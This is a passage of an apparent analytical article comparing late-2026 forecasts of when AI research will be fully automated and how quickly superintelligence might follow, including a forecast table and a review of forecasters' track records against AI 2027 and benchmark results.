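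The November evidence bears much more on when the transition would happen than on how long it would take. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that full automation is coming sooner, because AI is already helping more than expected and improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, which he says "could still go either way". He is therefore less bullish than the AI Futures Project, but he still expects automation to make progress much faster, even if the pace does not keep rising.

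Forecasters have also adjusted the length of the transition by hand. The August simulation left out how AI could help design and produce chips, so Lifland shortened the transition and Halstead capped its length in many of the runs. Halstead also made the transition last at least six months in a quarter of the runs, in case real research has unavoidable delays that the model leaves out.

Another approach is to lengthen the timeline of *AI 2027*, a scenario that goes from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If everything continued at that rate, the same transition would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the 65% to 75%.

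This is a reasonable way to adjust the transition's start date but a weak way to adjust its length, because the pace in 2025 depended mainly on human researchers and new chips, while the length would depend on how well automated researchers could improve software. A scenario could predict faster progress in 2025 than occurred and still overestimate how long the transition would take.

### What divides the forecasters

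In November, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. By superintelligence he means AI much better than people at almost everything, so both full automation and the transition to AGI would have to happen within that year.

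The other forecasts use different milestones and deadlines, which makes them look further apart or closer together than they are. All of them assume that nobody slows development substantially.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | SAR | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | November 2027 | About 33% |
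| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert | End of 2028 | Above 50% |
| Erdil | The same as Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | About 20% |

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about how far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips. In their conversation with Patel, Erdil says better AI might fit ten years of progress into six months, but only if it used the same chips and roughly the same real-world data so much more efficiently that the feedback loop continued through many tenfold improvements. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in this. In a 2025 paper, he and Matthew Barnett had doubted that such a loop would last beyond a single tenfold improvement, or a little over three doublings.

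Kokotajlo thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it could come in 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate a lot afterwards, but is somewhat uncertain about this. Patel was surprised by how much he and Kokotajlo agreed. Both think a 20% chance of superhuman AI before 2029 is high enough that governments should prepare for it.

Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project mostly about the date. He expects TED-AI or something stronger to follow quickly once a SAR exists, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal case. He points out that with exponential growth, a small change in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when a milestone arrives. He would still be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

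Christiano's forecast also depends on his argument that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still outcompete people in the outside world. If AI instead has to learn many skills from real-world results that are slow to arrive, full automation could still happen on his schedule, but superintelligence might not follow within the year.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects expert-level AI in every field by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. He changed his mind over about three months. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. His crucial assumption is that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is already good at.

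Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to invent new fields of mathematics, but argues that AI companies don't need this. They need methods that work, and many of these come from persistently combining existing ideas. One of his examples is the transformer, which a researcher he knows thinks could have been invented two years earlier. His argument is persuasive about finding candidate methods, but less so about choosing among them when each serious test requires a large training run.

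Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November, as the AI Futures Project's figures suggest, the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in six months. If it grew by the same factor in each of the next two half-years, progress would be almost ten times as fast by November 2027. The 12 months to that date would contain about four years of ordinary progress, compared with 1.7 if the pace stopped rising.

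But two points can't establish an exponential trend, especially when both are uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, AI's speed-up in November would be only about 1.24 times, hardly more than the figure assumed for May. The extra speed from AI would then have grown by a fifth in six months, and the same extrapolation would give almost no further acceleration.

### How good are the forecasters' records?

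Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and Todd finds that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

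The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd had also forecast a score of 32% at the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but the score was already 94% in September.

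Forecasters have sometimes been fairly accurate in predicting benchmark scores over short periods. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on a benchmark of AI research tasks. They again underestimated progress in other areas, forecasting 60% for computer use and 62% for cybersecurity when the actual scores were 72.6% and 82%.

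*AI 2027* has one of the better forecasting records. Todd, who calls its transition especially aggressive, cites the finding that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues also calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is now about five months ahead of the scenario.

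This record is a good reason to take Kokotajlo's dates seriously and a reason to discount forecasts from people who expected little progress by now. It doesn't show every fast forecast is right. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by this point. The AI Futures Project revised its model to forecast slower progress in December 2025, but METR's findings contradicted one of the project's main reasons for the change.

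These forecasts cover benchmarks, revenue and how much AI helps human researchers, all before full automation, so they have not yet tested anyone's view of the transition itself. Someone could have predicted all of that correctly and still be wrong about r, the value of a million parallel researchers or how far a human-level model is from AGI. In *AI 2027*, the automated coder arrives in March 2027, so even the part of the scenario that leads up to the transition won't end for another three months.
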